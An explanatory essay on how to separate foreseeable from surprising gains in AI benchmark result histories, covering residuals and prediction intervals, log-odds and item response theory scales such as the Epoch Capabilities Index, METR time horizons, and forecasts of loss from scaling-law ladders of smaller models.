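# Separating expected from surprising capability gains in benchmark result histories

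## What it means for a benchmark result to be expected

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them with one another and over time. A record, also called the state of the art, is a result better than every earlier published one. A benchmark's result history is the dated sequence of its records. Result histories exist for mathematics, programming, computer use and many other areas, and they are among the main evidence on how fast AI is improving.

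A new record usually includes some gain that people could have roughly predicted by extending an earlier pattern, and some that the pattern did not imply. Separating the two is useful because developers and governments can prepare for foreseeable gains. A large unforeseen gain needs explaining, since the score may be wrong, the prediction method may have been poor, or AI may have started to improve in a new way.

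Scores on FrontierMath, a test of several hundred original mathematics problems, rose a long way in under two years. The research group Epoch AI built the test with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a model earns one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The main part of the test, Tiers 1–3, originally had 300 problems, of which Epoch AI kept 290 private. Tier 4 had another 50 problems, which were harder still.

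When Epoch AI introduced the test in late 2024, none of the six leading models it ran solved more than 2% of the problems. Within weeks OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record to 24%. By the end of 2025 the record was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 94% for September 2026. Scores on Tier 4 also rose, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, gives 98%, which leaves almost no room for a higher score.

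The jump from 2% to 24% looks unforeseeable, since the result history then held little more than its opening value. The year-long climb from 24% to about 41% looks more predictable. The last step, 53 points in roughly nine months, looks like a sudden jump, although a good part of it came from a correction to the test. These are only impressions, and measuring how much of each step someone could have foreseen requires a few definitions.

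### Residual and surprise

Call the observed score y. The baseline prediction, written ŷ, is the score that a stated method would have given using only information available before the result. The residual is the difference between them:

e = y − ŷ

If r is the previous record, the whole gain divides exactly into an expected part and a residual:

y − r = (ŷ − r) + (y − ŷ)

The residual can be negative, because a new record may be a real advance on the old one and still fall short of what the baseline implied.

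A residual of five points means little until one knows how far the method usually misses. The predictive standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of a miss when the method is sound, and dividing by it puts residuals from different benchmarks on a common footing:

z = e / σ

A prediction interval is the range in which a new result should fall with a stated probability if the baseline method is right. With normally distributed errors and plenty of data, the 95% interval runs from 1.96σ below the prediction to 1.96σ above it. A result outside the interval counts as a surprise. The 95% level is a convention, and even if the baseline method is right, about one result in twenty will count as a surprise.

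A result is therefore surprising only relative to a baseline and a date. For the FrontierMath score of 40.7%, the simplest baseline is to assume that the record will not change. A forecaster using it just before o3 would have predicted 2% and been wrong by almost 39 points, but a few weeks later the prediction would have been 24% and the error about 17 points. Human forecasts also differed. The median answer in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 40%, almost exactly right, while Todd had estimated in August 2025 that models would reach only 32% by the end of 2026. A statement such as "the 2025 result was in line with expectations" is incomplete unless it specifies whose expectations they were and when they were formed.

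### What a prediction can draw on

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers forecasts from expert surveys, crowds and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of past trends. These forecasts concern the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work, a much vaguer target than a benchmark score. For benchmarks, it helps to sort the methods by the information they use.

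The easiest information to get is the history of earlier scores and their dates. A forecaster can fit a line or curve to these scores and extend it without knowing how any of the models were made, but the forecast assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same pace.

A forecaster can instead predict a model's score from its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. This works whatever the date, provided that scores have risen regularly with training compute. A developer can do something similar in-house by training a series of small models and extrapolating their results to a large one. But the forecaster has to know or guess the new model's compute before the result comes out.

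Expectations can also come from human judgement, which can take in anything: trends, rumours of a new method, the effort that companies put into a particular test. But nobody can rerun it. A line fitted to the scores of 2024 gives the same prediction today as it would have given then, so a researcher can backtest it by fitting it on older data and scoring it on later data. A person who already knows what happened in 2025 cannot forecast it without hindsight, so human forecasts count only if somebody wrote them down beforehand.

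These sources can lead to different expectations for the same result. Suppose a benchmark has had seven record scores, set three months apart and rising by about one point a month to 42%. Six months after the last record, a new model scores 60%. Its developer had announced that it would use ten times the training compute of the previous record holder, and among earlier models each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 16 points. A panel of experts had also made a forecast.

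| Basis of the prediction | ŷ | σ | e | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores and dates | 48 | 4 | +12 | 3.0 | Surprise |
| Training compute | 58 | 5 | +2 | 0.4 | Expected |
| Expert panel | 52 | 6 | +8 | 1.3 | Expected |

These verdicts are consistent with one another. The score was out of line with the trend over time but in line with the trend in compute, so what was unusual about this model was how much compute its developer used. Whether anyone could have foreseen that is a separate question, which a forecaster would have had to answer to predict the score a year ahead. The panel's result is weaker evidence than its verdict suggests, because its wide interval would have accommodated any score from about 40% to 64%. A large enough σ gives a low z for any score, so a low z counts in a method's favor only if σ was also small.

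### Where a residual comes from

Part of any residual is chance in the measurement. If a model would solve a proportion p of all problems of a given kind, and the test contains n of them marked right or wrong, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 40.7% on FrontierMath's 290 private problems, this gives 2.9 percentage points, so chance in the selection of problems could plausibly move the score by five or six points either way. Chance has a much larger effect on small tests. Epoch AI ran models on 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so each problem was worth about two points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record there with 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and that the difference was not statistically significant. The score was a record by the definition above, but it gave almost no evidence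 about which model was better.

Changes to the test are a bigger problem, because they shift every later score in the same direction and the standard error does not account for them. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1–3 alone. Only the 94% score from September 2026 came after this correction, so it does not form a continuous series with the earlier scores of 2%, 24% and 41%.

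One model makes it possible to estimate the size of the break. On the old version of Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the new version the same model has 82.46%, as listed in The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark scores. Taking all the figures as scores on Tiers 1–3, the rise from 40.7% to 94% then breaks down as follows:

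- about 9 points from newer models on the old version (40.7% to 50%);
- about 32 points from the change of version, with no new model (50% to 82.46%);
- about 12 points from newer models on the new version (82.46% to 94%).

So only about 21 of the 53 points reflect better models on an unchanged test. This figure is rough because the settings of the two runs may have differed. It also depends on the choice of scale, since a point gained near the top may not represent the same progress as a point gained in the middle. The other 32 points were real too. If faulty problems had been holding scores down, models were already better at this mathematics than the earlier records indicated, and the correction moved their improvement to the wrong date in the result history.

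Another part of the residual comes from the fitted line. A forecaster estimates its slope from a limited number of results, and a small error in the slope grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For a straight line the predictive variance is

σ² = s² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here n is the number of past results, the xᵢ are their dates, x̄ is the average date, x₀ is the date of the prediction, and s is the scatter of past results around the line. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the scatter of the new result, which includes measurement noise and ordinary differences between models. The other two terms account for uncertainty about where the line runs. In the invented case above, a scatter of 2.8 points gives σ = 4.0 for a prediction six months past the last record, and 6.5 for one two years past it. With only seven records, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about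 2.6, rather than the 1.96 of a normal distribution. The six-month interval runs from roughly 38% to 58%, so the score of 60% is only just outside it.

The formula has no term for a change in the pattern of progress, such as one caused by a new training method or a sudden increase in spending, because the baseline assumes that the old pattern still holds. This omission makes z informative, because z compares the residual with what noise and uncertainty in the line could together produce. When the residual is far larger than that, a change in the pattern and a fault in the test both become serious possible explanations, and a single z is not enough to distinguish them.

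### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

How developers make models determines what could count as a change in the pattern. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In post-training, developers train the model further until it is fit for use, for instance on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A reasoning model has been trained to write out long working before it answers. Such models, including o3, have been common since September 2024. A forecaster who had fitted a line only to older models, which mostly answered straight away, would have had no data on what this kind of training could add.

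The idea that some aspects of progress are far more predictable than others predates reasoning models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, was an early and influential statement of it. The paper describes loss as predictable. As developers increase model size, data and training compute together, loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The residuals were close to zero across dozens of data points and several orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues argued that this reliability gave companies a reason to invest in larger models, because it lowered the risk of the investment.

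They contrast this with particular abilities. In adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters reached 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, reached 80%. Someone who had extended the scores of the smallest models in a straight line would have predicted almost 0% for the largest, and been wrong by nearly 80 percentage points. Someone who had also seen the 13-billion version's score would have had some warning that accuracy had begun to rise. Whether a result is expected therefore depends on the size of the models already tested, just as it depends on the date of the prediction.

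Their other two examples are weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. Those sizes differ nearly fiftyfold, so the comparison alone cannot show whether the ability arrived suddenly or built up steadily. On programming problems, the share of a Google model's attempts that succeeded rose from 6% to 13% as its size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The share had barely improved over the previous hundredfold increase in size, but the rise was only seven points.

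Loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because loss is an average over many kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of that text. A model can improve sharply on those sums while the average barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They did not claim to know when or why a given ability would jump, and later researchers have disputed how much of the abruptness comes from the scoring scale.

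Their paper also gives a reason to expect broad measures to be easier to predict than narrow ones, since lower loss was loosely associated with better average performance across many tasks. But narrow measures can matter more for safety, because a harmful ability may be like three-digit addition, a single skill that is missing from every small model a developer tests and present in the large one.

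## Choosing a scale on which progress can be extended

Most baseline predictions extend a line through earlier results, so they depend on the scale the forecaster uses. Suppose a record rose from 80% to 90% in a year. A straight line through the percentages reaches 100% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after that. A straight line on the log-odds scale, explained below, reaches 95% and then 98%.

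### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, which often differ from 0% and 100%. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%, and a model that answers every question correctly still loses points wherever the answer key is wrong. Between these limits, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this shape roughly fits benchmark scores both over time and as training compute grows. A straight-line forecast will therefore be too low if it is based only on the flat lower part of the curve, and too high if it extends the steep middle.

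Log-odds straighten out much of this curve. If a model solves a proportion p of the problems, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the scale has no upper or lower end. Some gains that look alike in percentages differ a good deal on it:

| Gain | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
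| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

On a log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success.

If the floor g and the ceiling c are known, the forecaster should rescale the raw score s before taking log-odds:

p = (s − g) / (c − g)

Suppose that 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, so a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. A rise from 80% to 85% is then a gain of 0.35 in raw log-odds, but 0.75 if scores are rescaled so that 90% counts as perfect, because the model has eliminated half of its remaining real errors. The ceiling is usually unknown until someone audits the test, so log-odds near the top of an unaudited benchmark are not very reliable.

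Measuring in log-odds changes the earlier analysis of FrontierMath. Correcting the test accounted for three fifths of the rise from 40.7% to 94% in percentage points, but only about half in log-odds (1.55 of 3.13 units). Newer models added 0.38 units on the old version and 1.20 on the corrected one, although the two gains were similar in percentage points. The jump from 2% to 24% was 2.74 units, more than newer models have added since.

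That last comparison depends heavily on the 2% score, which is about six correct answers out of 290. Near 0% and 100%, log-odds magnify noise as well as small differences. For a score p on n problems, the standard error in log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.42 at 2% and 0.12 at 40.7%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Whether large models gain abilities suddenly depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose steeply.

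Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had produced many of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps arose under two rules. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, and the other rule, for multiple choice, only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by their distance from the correct string, scores improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more problems also showed that small models did slightly better than chance.

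Suppose an answer consists of k tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the model gets credit for the answer with probability p to the power k.

| Accuracy per token | 3-token answer | 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
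| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily down the table, but the ten-token score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. Converting the scores to log-odds removes most of this curve. The first four steps in the ten-token column are then 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5, which is close to a straight line. But a forecaster could draw that line only with a test large enough to tell 0.1% from 0.6%. With 290 problems, the expected numbers of correct answers at those scores are only 0.3 and 1.8.

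This explanation shows how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but not that the underlying improvement was smooth, or why it began at one model size and not another. In the three-digit addition results from Ganguli and colleagues, treating each answer as three independent digits converts whole-answer scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% into implied per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. The jump is gentler, but someone who had seen only the smallest models would still have had little reason to expect 93%. Forecasters also need the models' individual answers or probabilities to use the smoother measure, and developers often publish only the final percentage.

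Exact match is sometimes the right scoring rule. A program with one broken line may be useless, so a user who needs the whole program cares about the whole-answer score. In that case, a sudden rise in usefulness can be real even if the model's accuracy on each line improved gradually. A sensible way to forecast the whole-answer score is to extrapolate per-line accuracy, which changes more smoothly, and then convert the prediction.

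### Item response theory

Log-odds make scores on a single benchmark easier to extrapolate, but leading models approach the ceiling of most benchmarks within a few years. To follow progress for longer, a forecaster needs to put easy and hard tests on a common scale. Researchers in educational testing used item response theory to solve the same problem for students who had sat different exams.

The theory gives each test-taker an ability, C, and each test item a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability moves above difficulty.

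Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The discrimination, α, also called the slope, measures this. Together these quantities give the two-parameter logistic formula, named for the two parameters that describe each item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Rearranged, it becomes a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

So the log-odds of a benchmark score measure ability, apart from an unknown shift (the difficulty) and an unknown stretch (the slope).

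Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of how much a benchmark's slope affects the size of score gains. On its index, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The 20-point gain on WeirdML and the 47-point gain on ARC-AGI therefore reflect the same amount of progress. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

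In an invented example of the stitching, model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C has taken only a hard one, and model B has taken both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

1. A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so A's ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Call this level 0.
2. B scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The log-odds are about 2, so B is at level 2.
3. B scores 12% on the hard benchmark. The log-odds are about −2, so the hard benchmark is at level 4.
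4. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so C is also at level 4.

C is therefore four units above A, although the two never took the same test. The comparison depends entirely on B. Real data contain many such links, which give slightly different estimates, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

### From the Rosetta Stone paper to the Epoch Capabilities Index

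Ho and colleagues applied this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single item because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Their 1,324 scores covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

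The fit used neither dates nor training compute, yet the abilities of leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, which makes the scale attractive for extrapolation. The scale is weakest at the top, because the newest and hardest benchmarks have few high scores. The data cover only the flat beginning of their curves, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates their difficulty. A forecast for a benchmark on which every model still scores near zero is therefore particularly uncertain, even when the forecast of general ability is good.

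Epoch AI uses the same formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. It fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. Only the differences between values are meaningful, so 150 doesn't mean 15% more capable than 130. In November 2026 the highest value was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

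Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index on 4 November 2026. The earlier method produced the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. The new one is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Each model's published value is the average of its range, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

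The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the typical miss is 10 points in the middle of the range but only about 4 at an expected score of 95%. This is useful for computing residuals, because it allows the same miss to be ordinary on one benchmark and surprising on another.

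The log-odds of a 100% score are infinite, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. A limit of 99.99% would give 9.2. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, taken alone, that difference amounts to 11 index points. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect in the full index but does not remove it, as the title of *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) indicates. The choice of limit, made for computational convenience, could matter more as leading models reach perfect scores on more of the older tests.

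### Old values move

ECI values for old models can change even when nobody has retested them. In the invented case above, suppose a second run shows B scoring 8% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%. The hard benchmark's level rises from 4 to about 4.4, and C's ability rises with it, although C's score is still 50%. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that values may shift in this way as new models and results enter the fit, and that the two anchor points may also change.

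Published figures suggest that the shifts can be large enough to alter a trend. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, three early reasoning models from OpenAI (o1-mini, o1 and o3) have abilities of 2.16, 2.28 and 2.51, so the step from o1-mini to o1 is about half the size of the step from o1 to o3. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the values are 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1, and the first step is larger than the second, at 6.0 points against 4.4. A line through these three models would therefore have bent upwards in 2025 and downwards in 2026. The change of units cannot explain this, because it would stretch both steps by the same factor. Differences in the models' reasoning settings might explain some of it, and o1-mini's 90% interval is five points wide.

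For this reason, a forecaster should never combine values from different editions of the index. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. Subtracting that from Claude Fable 5.2's November value of 174 mixes a real difference between models with a change of method. Re-estimation also complicates backtests. The current value for o1 draws on results published long after o1's release, so a test of what someone could have predicted in early 2025 needs either the values published at that time or a new fit restricted to the scores then available.

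### Time horizon

The other common scale measures difficulty in human working time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025 in work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The researchers time people with relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

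Mathematically, this is item response theory again. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

The logarithm of the time horizon represents ability, and the logarithm of the time humans take represents difficulty. The ECI infers difficulties from the models' own scores, whereas the time horizon gets them by timing people, which gives its scale a unit that people can understand.

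A time horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds on about half the tasks of that length in that collection. It does not mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in a working day. The horizon is much shorter if a higher success rate is required. With α = 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours has an 80% time horizon of only two hours.

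Human completion times depend on who does the tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a critique of these scales, cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. A tenfold difference equals more than three doublings of the time horizon. This has little effect on a trend as long as the same kind of people are timed on all the tasks, but it makes the absolute number of hours much less reliable than it sounds. Estimates for the strongest models are also imprecise, because few tasks in the collection are long enough for those models to fail.

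Forecasters normally extend the logarithm of the time horizon, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. Lewis shows why a linear scale would be strange by comparing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, the improvement between those two versions would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings.

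The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their ability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This conversion was fitted to data from one period and may not hold for much stronger models.

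### How much of ability is general

All these scales describe a model with one number. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest test of that idea in *AI Cartography*. They analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks, and compared several accounts of why models that do well on one question tend to do well on others. One account had a single general ability, and another had six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark. A third, the bifactor model, combined a general ability with a separate leftover ability for each benchmark.

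The single-ability model scored 0.90 at predicting answers it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bifactor model and the model with six unrelated abilities both scored 0.95, but the six-ability model reproduced the correlations between benchmarks poorly. Hardy and colleagues concluded that a strong general factor is real and that each benchmark also measures something specific to it. Even the bifactor model left some links between questions unexplained.

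The two components responded to different things, and this difference matters most for prediction. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. The same increase went with a rise of 0.52 in the leftover ability for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and with changes between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five benchmarks. Tuning models to follow instructions went with a rise of 1.82 in the leftover ability for IFEval, a test of following instructions, where size made almost no difference. A forecaster who knows only a model's size can therefore make a useful estimate of its general ability, but may be far off on a benchmark that the developer's post-training happened to favor.

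These results describe open models, many of them variants of the same few originals, and may not carry over exactly to the leading commercial models. Those models also have specialities, which Epoch AI measures by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using these figures to compare long-run rates of progress between fields, because of how they are scaled, but they can still reveal a one-off jump.

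Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software engineering than their general ECI implies through most generations, and worse on mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap may be closing, since for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was within one point. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page that summarises the work of the statistician in charge of the index, gives these values for September 2026:

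| Model | General ECI | Math-ECI | SWE-ECI (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra led on the general index and trailed on software. Gaps of this size matter when someone uses the index to predict a particular benchmark. On a mathematics benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a four-point advantage raises the expected score from 50% to about 70%. A residual of 20 percentage points could therefore come from a speciality that the developer's earlier models already had, with no change in the pace of progress. A careful baseline would include the developer's usual strengths as well as the general trend.

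### Scales without natural units

Lewis's more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has natural units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 100 to 110 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 140 to 150, although Epoch AI says that in theory they should be equally impressive. The spacing comes from the logistic curve, which the researchers chose and assume has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The spacing also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, the fit may turn some of that sharpness into apparent progress. Lewis suspects that this contributed to the speed-up that both the ECI and the time horizon show around 2024.

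This is a serious objection to claims such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last year", but it matters less for forecasts of scores. Suppose that a baseline gives a 95% prediction interval of 150 to 160 on the ECI. A forecaster can convert both ends of the interval and the result to any other scale that preserves the order of the models without changing whether the result falls inside the interval. The residual and z will change, because the new scale stretches some distances more than others.

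The shape of a trend depends on the scale used to measure it. If the time horizon rose from one hour to two in a year, a straight line in hours predicts three hours next year, while assuming that the horizon doubles every year predicts four. Neither scale is correct by definition. Because the scale is part of the baseline, a forecaster has to state it in advance and can justify it only by its record in backtests, with errors measured in the scores or hours that people want to predict.

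## Predicting a large model from smaller ones trained the same way

A developer can predict a new model's performance under better-controlled conditions than outsiders can. Before a large training run, it can train a series of much smaller models with the same data, architecture and training method. Researchers call this series a ladder. If performance changes regularly up the ladder, the developer can extrapolate to get a baseline prediction for the large model.

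### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

The prediction usually takes two steps, because pretraining loss changes more regularly with compute than benchmark scores do. The first step fits a scaling law to the losses of the small models:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks. The second step converts loss into a score. One common choice is an S-shaped curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

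ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(L₀ − L)

L₀ is the loss at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. In an invented example, a developer has trained three small models and wants to forecast the performance of a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.200 | 0.7% |
| 10^19 | 2.750 | 6.0% |
| 10^20 | 2.435 | 23.6% |
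| 10^22 (forecast) | 2.060 | 67% |

1. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.450, and the second lowered it by 0.315, which is 70% as much. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase brings 70% of the previous drop.
2. The next two drops are therefore 0.221 and 0.154, which gives a loss of 2.060 at 10^22 FLOP. The corresponding values are E = 1.70 and α = 0.155.
3. The three scores lie on the second curve with k = 5 and L₀ = 2.2. At a loss of 2.060 the log-odds are 0.7, so the forecast score is 67%.

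The forecast depends heavily on the irreducible loss. Without it, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the same three models give a forecast loss of 1.84 and a score of 86%. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring one such ladder, warns that the simpler fit predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

Small errors grow at both steps. Suppose the third model's loss had, by chance, been 2.445 instead of 2.435. The second drop would then be only 68% of the first, the estimate of E would rise from 1.70 to 1.80, and the forecast loss would be 2.098. With the second curve unchanged, the forecast score would fall to about 62%. A 0.4% error in one small model's loss would therefore cause a 1.8% error in the forecast loss and a 6.5% error in the forecast score.

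How much the second step magnifies an error depends on where the large model falls on the curve. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about six points near 50%, but by only about one point near 95%. A forecast can therefore look very accurate just because the benchmark was almost solved.

### How well loss forecasts have done

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. On the published graph, the forecast almost exactly matches the actual loss. But OpenAI gave no figure for the error and withheld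 the model's size and training compute, so outsiders could not check the extrapolation.

Marin, an open research project, has since made a forecast that outsiders can check. The largest model in its Delphi ladder has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast, which the team registered in advance, was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself.

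The choice of formula can matter as much as the data. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on Delphi, fitting them to 81 small runs and testing them on seven larger ones. The Delphi team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats (the usual unit of loss, based on natural logarithms). A plain fit of the Chinchilla formula, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, had an error of 0.149, about eight times as much. A machine-learned correction to the Chinchilla fit did best, at 0.009, but its error was 0.032 on the largest model, compared with 0.006 on the models with a tenth of the compute.

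The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Many researchers train every model in a ladder on the same number of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fit fragile. If D is always 20 times N, for example, the last two terms shrink together, and the data contain little information about which one caused the improvement. Very different values of A and B then fit the small models about equally well but can give different forecasts for a large model with a different token-to-parameter ratio.

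The small models also need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they kept the best of 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a scaling law fitted to badly tuned small models can have the wrong slope.

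Even well-tuned ladders become unreliable when extrapolated far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at every size. The fitted curves agreed closely near the small models but diverged beyond them, because the estimates of E varied widely. The invented example had the same problem, where a change of 0.01 in one loss moved E by 0.10.

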